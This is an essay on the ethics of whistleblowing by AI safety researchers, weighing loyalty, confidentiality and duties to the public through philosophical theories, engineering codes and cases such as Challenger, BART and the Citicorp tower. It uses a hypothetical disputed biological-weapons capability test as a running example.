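An employee who has signed no agreement might still owe the company loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes loyalty as a disposition to stay committed to an association one values for its own sake, and to protect its interests, or at least not endanger them, even when that requires sacrifice. Taking a concern outside the company often endangers its interests.

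The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that a company is not a proper object of loyalty. As Corvino explains in *Loyalty in business?* (2002), Duska thought that loyalty belongs only in relationships that call for self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment is not one of them. A company employs people to make a profit, employees work for pay and a career, and neither owes the other more than they agreed to. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, a whistleblower on this view has to weigh what they owe society against what they owe themselves, given the likely reprisals.

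Corvino disputes both of Duska's premises, and the one about reward seems too strict, since people expect a good deal from their friends and are still loyal to them. Duska's account also fits some AI researchers poorly, because people may join a safety team out of belief in the company's stated mission. But loyalty to a mission can be a reason to speak. Subjects of bad medieval kings used to say they were loyal to the crown but not to the king. A researcher who thinks executives have abandoned the company's safety commitments could say much the same.

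Robert Larmer replied to Duska in 1992 that employees can owe their employer loyalty and still blow the whistle without betraying it. He thought that loyalty means serving the employer's real interests, which may differ from what the employer wants, and that acting immorally is never in those interests. Purdy summarizes his more practical argument that whistleblowing deters wrongdoing and so protects the company's reputation in the long run. This argument is convincing when a company is about to publish a falsehood that will probably be exposed, but less so when a company is risking other people's safety legally and profitably. Larmer could insist that taking the risk still damages the company morally, but its shareholders might not consider avoiding that damage to be in their interest.

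Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, accepts that whistleblowing is a real breach of loyalty, and says it also involves dissent and accusation. A dissenter should get the facts right, someone who breaches loyalty should first look for another way, and an accuser should be fair to the accused. Her account is the most useful of the three for a researcher, who may do one of these things without the others. Saying "These runs need repeating" is dissent, but saying "My manager falsified the system card" is also an accusation and needs much better evidence.

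Loyalty to colleagues is harder to dismiss than loyalty to a company. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, set out the view that an employee who discloses information also lets down fellow workers who may not approve. Duska's objection to company loyalty does not apply to colleagues, since they are people who may have trusted and helped the researcher. It would be decent to leave out their names and not to pass on their private messages without a strong reason. But Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, holds that loyalty is not always a virtue, even though disloyalty is always a vice. Colleagues who wanted help hiding a serious danger would be asking for loyalty that is not a virtue.

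### Reasons for secrecy without a contract

There would be good reasons not to publish everything on a researcher's laptop even if a court struck down the confidentiality agreement or a stranger found the laptop on a train.

The most serious of these reasons is that disclosure could create an information hazard. If the model explained in one run how to make a virus more dangerous, the transcript would be the best evidence that the researcher was right, but it might also help someone carry out an attack. The stranger on the train would have the same duty not to post it. The score alone is much less dangerous, although it could tell an attacker which model to try. This risk is a strong reason not to publish such material, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a government body that handles biological secrets securely.

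A rival company or a foreign state might also steal what a researcher exposes. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Details of training methods could help others build a similar model. Prindle Institute's *Sworn to Secrecy* lists the theft of ideas and threats to security as defensible grounds for confidentiality agreements. In AI the two often overlap, because the same file can be commercially valuable and dangerous if misused.

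Commercial secrecy has some moral weight of its own. A company that spent years developing a method has a fair complaint if an employee gives it to a competitor. But the complaint is about money, and companies can apply it too broadly. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* objects that courts too often refuse defendants access to the source code of software that helped convict them. Trade secrets can be given too much weight against the public's safety, just as they can against a defendant's liberty.

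Safety work depends on people writing down worries before they are sure of them. If staff expect any message they write to end up in a newspaper, they will phone instead or say nothing. The company and any later investigators then lose the records they need to catch its mistakes. Managers may also respond to a leak by letting fewer people see test results. The New York Times could report on the ignored warnings at OpenAI only because two employees had put their concerns in emails.

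The companies' strongest argument combines these reasons with doubt about whether one employee is in a position to decide. Kumar and Santoro describe a similar argument about government secrets by the political theorist Rahul Sagar. He argues that a leaker seldom knows the full context of a decision or all the effects of revealing it, and should not reveal the secret if they cannot account for those effects. An AI researcher may not know, for instance, that executives have already confidentially reported the fault to a government agency. A disclosure also can't be undone, while a researcher who waits can still disclose later. And if leaks cause a careful developer to lose its lead, a careless one may take its place, so a researcher who leaks for the sake of safety could leave everyone less safe.

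This is a serious case, and the point about partial knowledge applies to almost every researcher. But Kumar and Santoro reply that Sagar's standard is too demanding, because nobody who acts under uncertainty could meet it. They would ask instead whether the person has good evidence of a grave wrong. Waiting can do irreversible harm too, since a warning is of little use after an attack. The fear of losing the lead to a careless rival makes sense only if this developer is careful, which the researcher may have come to doubt. Sagar also complains that nobody elected the leaker, but that argument is weaker for private companies, whose executives the public did not elect either.

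### The promise in the hypothetical case

The researcher with the disputed biological-weapons test made an ordinary promise when joining the company, under no threat, and that promise plainly covers test results. If the three alarming runs were sound, the company is about to mislead the public and has no right to the researcher's help in doing so. If the runs were faulty, the promise holds in full, and a disclosure could damage an honest manager's reputation. The researcher does not know which is true, so it would be wiser to treat the promise as binding and ask what might outweigh it than to assume it has lapsed.

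How much there is to outweigh depends on what the researcher would reveal.

| What the researcher might reveal | Covered by the promise? | Reasons for secrecy apart from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion that the company's testing is unreliable | Probably not, if it gives no details | Few, beyond fairness to colleagues |
| The fact that 3 of 10 runs crossed the threshold | Yes | Moderate: it might draw attackers to the model |
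| The manager's messages about the runs | Yes | Moderate: colleagues may stop writing things down |
| The model's answers in those runs | Yes | Very strong: they might help someone make a weapon |
| The model's weights or training methods | Yes | Very strong: others could copy the model, and they would do little to settle the dispute |

An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would have forbidden sharing even the opinion in the first row. It would have given a former employee who signed it under threat of losing earned equity little moral reason to keep quiet about safety, though breaking it could still have been expensive.

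The researcher can also ask the company to release them from the promise. Sidgwick observes that the person who receives a promise can cancel it, which here means someone with the authority to speak for the company. The researcher could write to the head of safety for permission to show all ten runs to an independent evaluator before the release. If the manager is right about the fault, the company has little to fear from this. A refusal would not prove bad faith, because the evaluator might lack clearance for biological material. But if the company refused without giving a reason or offering another reviewer, it would have less reason to complain if the researcher later broke the promise.

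## What a researcher owes the public

The researcher who holds the disputed test results has no contract with the people a biological weapon might kill, so any duty to warn them must come from something other than a promise. The business ethicist Richard De George bases this duty on the harm that a warning could prevent. The philosopher Michael Davis bases it on the researcher's part in the wrong. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat it as part of the job. The three theories often imply the same answer, but they differ for some of the people most likely to face the choice in an AI company.

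### De George's five conditions

De George worked out his conditions in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces them in De George's own words. "As a rule of thumb", engineers and other employees of large corporations may go public about the safety of a product if:

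1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. their immediate superiors have not dealt with the problem, and they have exhausted every channel inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

For an engineer to have an obligation to go public, De George adds two conditions:

4. the engineer has "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
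5. there is strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

The reasoning starts from a duty to prevent harm to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George thinks this duty can outweigh loyalty to the employer if the harm is great enough. Because of the last two conditions, people don't have to ruin themselves over a warning that nobody would believe or act on.

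De George requires evidence only for the obligation to go public, not for permission. Read literally, his list would let a researcher go public on a hunch, as long as the hunch was right. The Ethics Centre requires documented evidence for permission, which is safer in a field where competent people read the same results differently. De George's rule of thumb also leaves open whether someone who fails to meet one of the first three conditions might still be justified. He is stricter about the obligation, for which he thought the extra conditions "have to be fulfilled".

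Later versions changed the wording in ways that matter when time is short. Under TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, employees need not exhaust every internal channel if doing so would be unreasonably dangerous for themselves or others. Disclosure need only be likely to prevent the harm, but it must do so "at reasonable cost". An AI researcher two weeks from a release might meet these conditions without taking the concern to the board.

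### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory, as he called De George's approach, does not fit what is known about real whistleblowers. He complained of "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule", and sorted them into three paradoxes:

- **Burden.** The standard theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so at little cost. Whistleblowers usually pay a heavy price, so the theory would rarely require anyone to become one.
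- **Missing harm.** Some whistleblowers reveal a serious wrong when there is no longer any harm to prevent, or when the wrong was never harmful in the ordinary sense.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, and often have little reason to expect that they will.

Davis concluded that the obligation should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, lists his six conditions. In outline, a person must reveal what they know when:

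1. they know it through their work for the organization;
2. they belong to the organization voluntarily;
3. they believe it is doing something seriously wrong;
4. they believe their own work will contribute to the wrong if they keep quiet;
5. they are justified in believing both of these things; and
6. both beliefs are true.

This removes the paradox of burden, because people must usually give up more to avoid doing wrong than to help others. A bus driver doesn't have to sacrifice their job to rescue a stranded motorist, but must sacrifice it if the alternative is obeying an order to run one over. Under this theory, people can also have a duty to speak out even when doing so has no prospect of success and the wrong causes no further harm.

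The sixth condition makes little difference to a researcher deciding whether to disclose, even though in AI they may not know who is right. Anyone who justifiably believes that their company is doing wrong will also think the belief is true. The condition matters mainly afterwards. If the three alarming runs turn out to have been faulty, Davis would say that the researcher had no duty to disclose them, even if the mistake was honest.

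In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) replies that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard view or misreadings of famous cases. The paradox of burden depends partly on which version of the standard view is used. De George's early wording of the fifth condition does not mention what the whistleblower stands to lose. Even if he takes this into account, a large sacrifice may make disclosure optional, and there is nothing paradoxical about admiring people who did more than they had to. Kline's main objection is that Davis cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even when this harms a company's reputation, jobs and share price. The public would have little reason to accept so much harm just to help employees keep their consciences clear.

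Davis's theory also has trouble with people who have left their organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the theory covers only current insiders, so it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco researcher. It would also exclude an AI tester who resigned a week before a release, even if the company kept using the tester's results to support a false claim.

### An ordinary duty of the job

De George and Davis both picture an individual who breaks with the organization. Ceva and Bocchiola argue that this kind of whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that whistleblowing becomes a duty when it is one of an organization's regular practices of public accountability. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they contrast the view that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience and a last resort ("Extrema Ratio") with the view that it is an ordinary duty that helps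 an organization correct itself ("Deontic"). They think the two views are useful together.

Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* explains the reasoning behind the organizational view. The roles in an organization depend on each other, so when one person misuses theirs, the whole organization stops working as it should, and the other members have a duty to help put it right. For instance, an internal investigator who reports corruption is just doing their job. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, call this an "ethics of office" and want oversight to rest primarily with an institution's own members.

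For a frontier developer, this might mean a written procedure that lets any employee demand an explanation of a disputed test result, with a deadline for the answer and a record that outsiders can inspect. Much of the duty would fall on the company, which would have to build the procedure and protect the people who used it. There is a case for holding developers to this even though they are private companies, because they invite the public to rely on their word when they publish safety frameworks and system cards.

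Jing objects that the theory assumes an organization that is already transparent and mostly works well, with only occasional wrongdoing. The theory fits an intelligence agency badly. An AI developer is somewhere in between, since it publishes rules for itself but keeps much of the evidence secret. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* criticizes a related theory by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, arguing that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop a wrong and their share of responsibility for it. Another common worry is that routine reporting makes colleagues distrust each other, but that depends a lot on what they report, since asking someone to repeat three tests, for example, doesn't accuse anyone.

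### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, 73 seconds after liftoff, and its seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals in a memo six months earlier.

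On the evening before the launch, Boisjoly and other engineers explained their concerns to NASA in a conference call, and Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the analysis. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and withdrew the advice. Although NASA was outside Thiokol, Boisjoly had broken no confidence, because Thiokol had authorized the call. The question for the theories is whether he should then have gone further, perhaps to more senior NASA officials or the press.

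Seven lives were at stake, and Boisjoly had told his superiors. Under De George's original wording, he would still have had to go to Thiokol's board, which he could hardly have reached overnight. Under the looser version, he could have gone outside the company at once. It is less clear whether he was obliged to. The coldest earlier launch had damaged the seals badly, but so had one at 75°F, and an impartial observer might have found the evidence incomplete. TU Delft points out that nobody claims space flight is absolutely safe, and that a disaster does not by itself prove the decision to launch was wrong. A midnight call to a newspaper would probably not have stopped a launch the next morning, but a call to the right official might have. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that those who made the final decision did not know the engineers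 still objected.

Davis's theory supports a duty to speak more strongly. Boisjoly knew about the danger through his job, and his own work had gone into the boosters. If Thiokol was wrongly risking lives to please its customer, then under this theory he had to speak even if he expected to fail. On Ceva and Bocchiola's view, Boisjoly had already done what his role required by giving his judgment and defending it. The failure lay with managers who could overrule him without explaining why to the people deciding whether to launch.

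In February 1986, Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission and gave it his memos, although Thiokol had wanted its engineers to volunteer as little as possible. This testimony is Davis's main test case. The astronauts were dead, so Boisjoly could no longer prevent the harm he had warned about. Davis accepts that falsifying such an important record would be a kind of harm, but if every falsehood counted as serious harm, De George's first condition would exclude very little. The testimony fits the complicity theory more easily, because Boisjoly's silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the investigation.

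De George's defenders can reasonably reply that the testimony could still prevent serious harm, though not to the Challenger crew. NASA had three other shuttles that used the same boosters, and an investigation that missed the cause could have led to more deaths. The testimony also differed from most whistleblowing because an official body had asked the questions. Ceva and Bocchiola would see answering them fully as the plainest form of accountability, and even someone who rejected all three theories could say that witnesses should not mislead investigators.

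### A tester and a colleague

Similar differences appear in the hypothetical biological-weapons test. Suppose the three alarming runs were sound, internal channels have failed, and a regulator could still delay the release. The draft system card cites the tester's seven other runs as evidence that the model did not reach the danger threshold. A colleague who works on the model's voice features learns of the alarming runs by chance, from the full results that another team left in a shared folder.

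De George's conditions apply equally to the tester and the colleague. They depend on the danger, the evidence and the chance of preventing harm, and the colleague's copy of the results is as convincing as the tester's. If the colleague had only heard about the runs over lunch, they would lack the documents that De George requires for an obligation.

For Davis, the tester has a clear duty because the tester's own work supports the false statement. Whether the colleague has one too depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is the false system card, the colleague's work on voice features didn't contribute to it. If the wrong is the release of a dangerous model, the colleague helped build that model, but so did nearly everyone else at the company, including the people who keep the data centers running. Unless the theory limits how direct a contribution must be, it would extend the duty very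 widely.

Both people have a duty under Ceva and Bocchiola's theory, because both belong to the organization that is failing. The duty is to use an established practice of accountability, so both should use the company's official route for staff to reach the regulator, if it has one. Without such a route, going outside becomes an individual act of dissent, which Ceva and Bocchiola would not call a duty. The table assumes that the route exists and that both people meet De George's other conditions, except where the case rules one out.

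| Who knows what | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's runs support a false card for a dangerous model | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| The card is false, but the model is harmless | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| The card is accurate, but the release is dangerous | Duty | Duty only if the release is itself a serious wrong | Unclear, since everyone may have done their job |
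| The manager removes the tester's runs from the false card | Duty | Probably no duty | Duty |
| The colleague has a copy of the results | Duty | Depends on how one describes the wrong | Duty |
| The colleague has only heard about the results | No duty, but possibly permission | Probably no duty | Duty to pass the concern on |

Many AI researchers worry most about an accurate card for a dangerous model, because a company may honestly describe a risk and legally take it anyway. De George's theory handles this case best, but it does worse when a company publishes a false card for a model that turns out to be harmless, since people who trust that card may also trust the next one. The weakness of Davis's theory is that a manager could end the tester's complicity by deleting seven runs from a document without making anyone safer. It seems best to treat preventing harm as a duty that anyone with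 good evidence can have, and complicity as a reason some people must sacrifice more to fulfil it.

### What whistleblowers lose

Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its regulator to deal with financial planners who were giving customers harmful advice, then went to the media in 2013. The Ethics Centre reports that the bank fired him, his family left under the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. His disclosures later helped bring about a national inquiry, and he received the Order of Australia. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator in 2015. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, pressure from the company's lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars.

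Stories like these can't show how common such losses are. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

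Other evidence better explains how retaliation happens. *Whistleblowing* draws on several years of phone calls that Martin took as president of Whistleblowers Australia. Callers typically described suffering reprisals and then complaining to official bodies, which gave no useful help. But people who had been treated well had little reason to phone him. *Mental Health as a Weapon* (Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver, 2018) is an in-depth empirical study of the role of mental health in retaliation. Someone under severe strain may look unstable, which makes their warning easier to dismiss.

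The most relevant collection of cases for AI comes from AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. AIWI identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026, 6 with names and 16 anonymously. The group worked from public records and asked the whistleblowers to review their entries, but did not contact the companies.

The people in the six named cases fared differently. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed, according to AIWI. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over research on the risks of language models. AIWI says she was pushed out, while Google described her departure as a resignation. Shane Jones warned regulators that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, and he still works at Microsoft. Three of the six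 later founded organizations.

AIWI found some effect on the company in all six named cases. This seems to be only weak evidence against Davis's paradox of failure, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect and concerns that changed nothing are less likely to become well known. AIWI credits only two of the six cases with significantly influencing new legislation.

All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Anonymity lowers the risk of retaliation but does not remove it. According to one of the cases, OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that had leaked to the press.

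When a critic loses a job, it can be hard to establish why. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to The Currency, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that the company denied the firing was connected to issues she had raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, called the affair "shady", but the timing fits either account. Beiermeister's reported opposition was internal, so her case does not show what happens to people who take concerns outside their organization, though it may discourage colleagues who believe her from raising their own.

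### How much a duty can demand

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies to whistleblowing the general rule that people need not make "huge personal sacrifices" for the interests of others, even important ones. Under this rule, the same disclosure could be a duty for one researcher and supererogatory for another.

Kenyon argues that a person's duty to blow the whistle should grow with their privilege, because less privileged people are likely to suffer worse reprisals. A senior AI researcher with savings and several job offers does risk less than a junior colleague whose visa depends on the employer. On this view, though, a company could release its staff from their duty by threatening them more harshly. The threat would excuse the staff, but the company would be to blame for their silence as well as for the danger.

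This rule is hard to apply to AI because the possible harms are so large. Suppose a warning has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an attack that would kill 10,000 people. It would save 100 lives on average, and few people would put a career ahead of 100 lives. But a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people would save 8,000 lives on average, so by the same reasoning a researcher would have to give up everything over a very remote fear. How much a researcher is obliged to sacrifice should therefore depend on how good the evidence is, as well as how bad the outcome could be.

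How much a researcher should sacrifice to warn the public should also depend on how much they contributed to the work. Davis's six conditions set no limit on that sacrifice, which is reasonable for someone whose results are the main support for a false safety claim, but it would be harsh to expect the same of an assistant who formatted the document.

The tester can end some of the complicity without giving up much, by refusing to approve the system card and asking in writing that the company not use the seven runs to support it. But this would not warn anyone. If the tester has convincing evidence and good reason to think the regulator would act on it, they probably have a duty to report it even if they lose their job, since people with these skills can often find another. That duty does not extend to losing their home, their health or the right to stay in the country, and a tester who kept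 quiet to avoid such a loss would not deserve blame. Legal protection, help with lawyers' fees or a colleague willing to sign the same letter would make reporting less risky and leave the tester with less of an excuse for silence.

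## What engineering codes require

The tester with the biological-weapons results has warned a manager about a danger and lost the argument. Engineers have faced this often enough that their professional societies have written rules for it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers, such as those who approve plans for bridges and buildings. The IEEE's members are mainly in electrical and computer engineering, while the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing as a whole. All three put the public first, but their codes differ on when a member must speak, whom to tell, and what to do about the employer's secrets.

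### The wording of the three codes

Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose judgment is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Because of that "and", telling the employer may not be enough, though the code does not name the other authority. Engineers must also refuse to complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

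The NSPE code has two confidentiality clauses that are not quite consistent. One forbids engineers to reveal information without the client's or employer's consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". The other forbids them to disclose confidential business affairs or technical processes without consent, with no exception. Read alone, the second clause would prohibit an engineer from giving a regulator the confidential facts that explain a danger.

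The IEEE code of ethics requires members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". A possible danger is enough, and the duty applies even if nobody has overruled the member. But the code does not specify who should receive the disclosure, so a member who promptly tells a manager has arguably complied. It also has no clause on employers' secrets, which leaves a member who has signed a confidentiality agreement without guidance. Members must be honest and realistic in claims based on available data, so the tester should not present three disputed runs as proof.

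ACM (2018) requires computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could hurt people. When an organization's leaders fail to respond, whistleblowing "may be necessary". The ACM's previous code, from 1992, limited the duty to dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The current code also covers smaller risks.

Both versions warn against bad reports. In the current one, "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and professionals should carefully assess the situation before they report. Even an honest mistake could count as misguided. If a fault in the set-up produced the tester's three alarming runs, a public warning might make people slower to believe the next one. The code does not forbid reports that turn out to be wrong, since such a rule would make the duty impossible to follow. As part of the assessment, the tester could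 have a colleague check the set-up.

The ACM code is the only one of the three with a rule on machine learning. It calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing risks in these systems. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it often or not deploy it, and anyone who finds a possible major risk must report it to "appropriate parties". The code permits disclosure of confidential information only when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organization's rules or the code itself, and only to "appropriate authorities". A deliberately false system card would qualify, because the code forbids false or misleading claims. It is less clear that an accurate card for a dangerous model would qualify, although the tester could argue that releasing a model with unpredictable risks breaks the rule on machine learning.

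| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Someone overrules the engineer, and life or property is in danger | Something might endanger the public or the environment | A system shows signs of a risk that might cause harm |
| Whom to tell | The employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | Not specified | Appropriate parties; outsiders possibly, if leaders fail to act |
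| Does the duty override confidentiality? | Yes, where the law or the code requires disclosure | Not addressed | Only for evidence of a violation, and only to appropriate authorities |

The NSPE code fits the tester's situation most closely, because the manager has rejected the tester's judgment on a matter of life and death. It also gives the firmest instruction to report a concern outside the organization. The ACM code's wording, "may be necessary", leaves that decision to the individual.

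### Three opinions on the NSPE code

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers, publishes opinions on how the code applies to specific situations. The opinions are educational and carry no penalty. Three from the 1980s explain when an engineer has a duty to report, when the engineer has only a right to do so, and what difference a promise of secrecy makes.

In NSPE Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defense company reviewed subcontractors' plans and found that one subcontractor's work would cause excessive costs and delays. He wrote memos urging management to reject it. Management disagreed, put a critical memo in his personnel file, and later placed him on three months' probation and warned that it might fire him. The board ruled that he had no duty to keep pressing the company or to report it, but that he had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience".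 The code required engineers to report to the authorities only when there was a danger to public health, safety and welfare. The board could have dismissed the case because nobody's safety was at stake, but it thought that large wastes of public money affected the public's welfare enough to give the engineer a right to object.

The engineer in Case 88-6 was the only licensed engineer in a position of responsibility in a city's government. Several food-processing plants sent vegetable waste into the city's sewage system, and the canning season overlapped with the rainy season. She warned the city administrator that the disposal plant could not handle the likely overflow. He replied that the city would face the problem when it came, and he ordered her to discuss it only with him. When she privately told other city officials, he gave responsibility for the system to a technician, put her on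 probation, and threatened to fire her if she raised it again. She kept advising the technician in secret. That winter, heavy storms filled the waste ponds, and the city had to either release waste water into the river or let the ponds overflow into it. State law required this to be reported to the state's water pollution authority.

The board ruled that she had not done enough. City officials were not the "proper authorities", because they had been disregarding the law themselves, and she should have known to tell the state. The board found it difficult to say exactly when she should have done so, but suggested the point at which she was "reasonably certain" that the city would do nothing and, in her professional judgment, a probable danger existed. It acknowledged that engineers often lose their jobs for whistleblowing, but refused to make an exception for that. It also criticized her for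 letting someone who was not an engineer overrule her on public safety, and did not accept that giving up responsibility for the plant counted as withdrawing from the project.

NSPE's *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989) gives the board's decision in Case 89-7, which centered on confidentiality. An engineer inspected an occupied 60-year-old apartment building for an owner who wanted to sell it "as is", under an agreement that made his report confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. Although the engineer was not an expert in those systems, he realized that the faults could injure the residents. He told the owner so and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but he told no one else.

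The board ruled that it was unethical not to tell the public authorities. One confidentiality clause barred engineers from disclosing a client's affairs, with no exception, but the board held that it should be read together with the rest of the code. The other confidentiality clause allowed disclosures that the code required, and the code required engineers to put public safety first. The board also relied on Case 84-5, in which an engineer thought a project needed a full-time representative on site to be safe, but "went along" when the client refused to pay for one. The board thought the engineer in Case 89-7 had done the same.

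This reading stretched the code in one respect. The duty to notify outsiders applied when someone overruled an engineer's professional judgment, but the owner had declined to fix the building without contradicting anything the engineer said. The board treated that refusal as close enough. In an earlier opinion, Case 76-4, the NSPE board had dealt with confidentiality more easily. It held that a consultant who told the authorities about an apparent danger to the public would not be disclosing the client's technical processes or business affairs. That approach would seldom help an AI researcher, because a test result describes the company's product directly.

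No one seriously disputed the danger in 88-6 or 89-7. The building's owner described the faults himself, and the city administrator assumed in replying that a problem was coming. The tester's manager, by contrast, says there is no danger because the runs were flawed. By the board's reasoning, neither a confidentiality agreement nor the fear of being fired would excuse the tester's silence about a plainly real danger. The board's phrase "probable danger" suggests that certainty is unnecessary, but the tester cannot tell from it how to weigh three disputed runs.

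### The BART engineers

BART planned to run its trains by computer, at up to 80 miles an hour. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, thought nobody at BART was properly supervising the contractor building the control system. He told his managers so in a series of memos from 1969 onward, as Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. In one memo he predicted that failures would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. His colleague Max Blankenzee raised similar worries and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, could not interest his managers in his concerns about careless installation and testing.

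In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Friedlander reports in *Case Three Engineers vs BART* that Hjortsvang later called this a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that he thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix went to the press, and in February 1972 the board voted by a large majority to back management. Management then worked out who had spoken to Helix, and in early March it fired all three without giving written reasons.

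BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later, on October 2, a short circuit corrupted a speed command, and a train accelerated instead of slowing down. It ran past the end of the Fremont station and injured a few people. Hjortsvang had predicted a different failure in his memo, so the crash alone would be limited evidence that he was right. But a panel of three distinguished engineers, working for the California State Senate, confirmed that the control system's engineering was below standard, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*.

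The profession's help came late and was uneven. Bruder had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the board meeting, and members of its local chapter looked into the engineers' claims and found them largely correct. Their report led the state legislature to investigate. But in November 1972, some of the society's officers accused the chapter of unethical conduct, citing a rule against criticizing other engineers. The society rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but soon withdrew from the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for BART's contractors. Roy Anderson, one of the chapter's investigators, concluded in *Ethical professionals without support* (Anderson, 1974) that engineering societies probably could not protect engineers who acted on their ethics.

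In January 1975, the IEEE filed an amicus brief, a legal argument from an organization that is not a party to the case, in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. The IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten term requiring the engineer to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires an engineer for obeying that term breaks the contract. It did not ask the court to decide whether the three engineers had been right about the trains. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* calls the filing the first time the IEEE supported a member over an ethical matter.

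No court ruled on the argument in this case, because the engineers settled soon afterward. They had sued for $885,000 and reportedly received $75,000. They were short of money, and their case was weakened because they had falsely denied being behind Helix's intervention when management asked. Unger judged that they had followed both the letter and the spirit of the NSPE code, and he saw nothing improper in how they had raised their concerns. The false denial is harder to defend, since they could have refused to answer. If a researcher lies to an investigator about a disclosure, the dispute may likewise shift from safety to the researcher's honesty.

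Under the reasoning of Case 88-6, the three engineers may also have had to go beyond BART's board. The board had the power to fix the control system, much as the city council in that case had the power to fix the problem there. Once the board sided with management, the engineers could have been reasonably certain that it would not act, and the appropriate authority might then have been a state body. They had little time to find one, because BART fired them within days.

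### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier, the structural engineer for the 59-story Citicorp tower in Manhattan, had nobody to overrule him, and the mistake he needed to report was partly his own. The tower's main outer columns stand under the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, he calculated that winds hitting it at an angle would strain some of its braces 40 percent more than expected. His firm had also accepted bolted joints in place of the stronger welded ones he had planned, and the strain on the bolted joints would rise by 160 percent. He estimated that a storm strong enough to destroy the tower would come about once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the device that reduced its swaying.

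Joe Morgenstern told this story in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, a 1995 article in The New Yorker. LeMessurier informed the architect, the bank and city officials, although he expected the news to ruin him. Welders strengthened the joints at night, and officials made plans to evacuate the area. But the bank's public announcement made the work sound routine, and a newspaper strike kept reporters from looking closely. Most of the people who lived and worked around the tower learned of the danger 17 years later.

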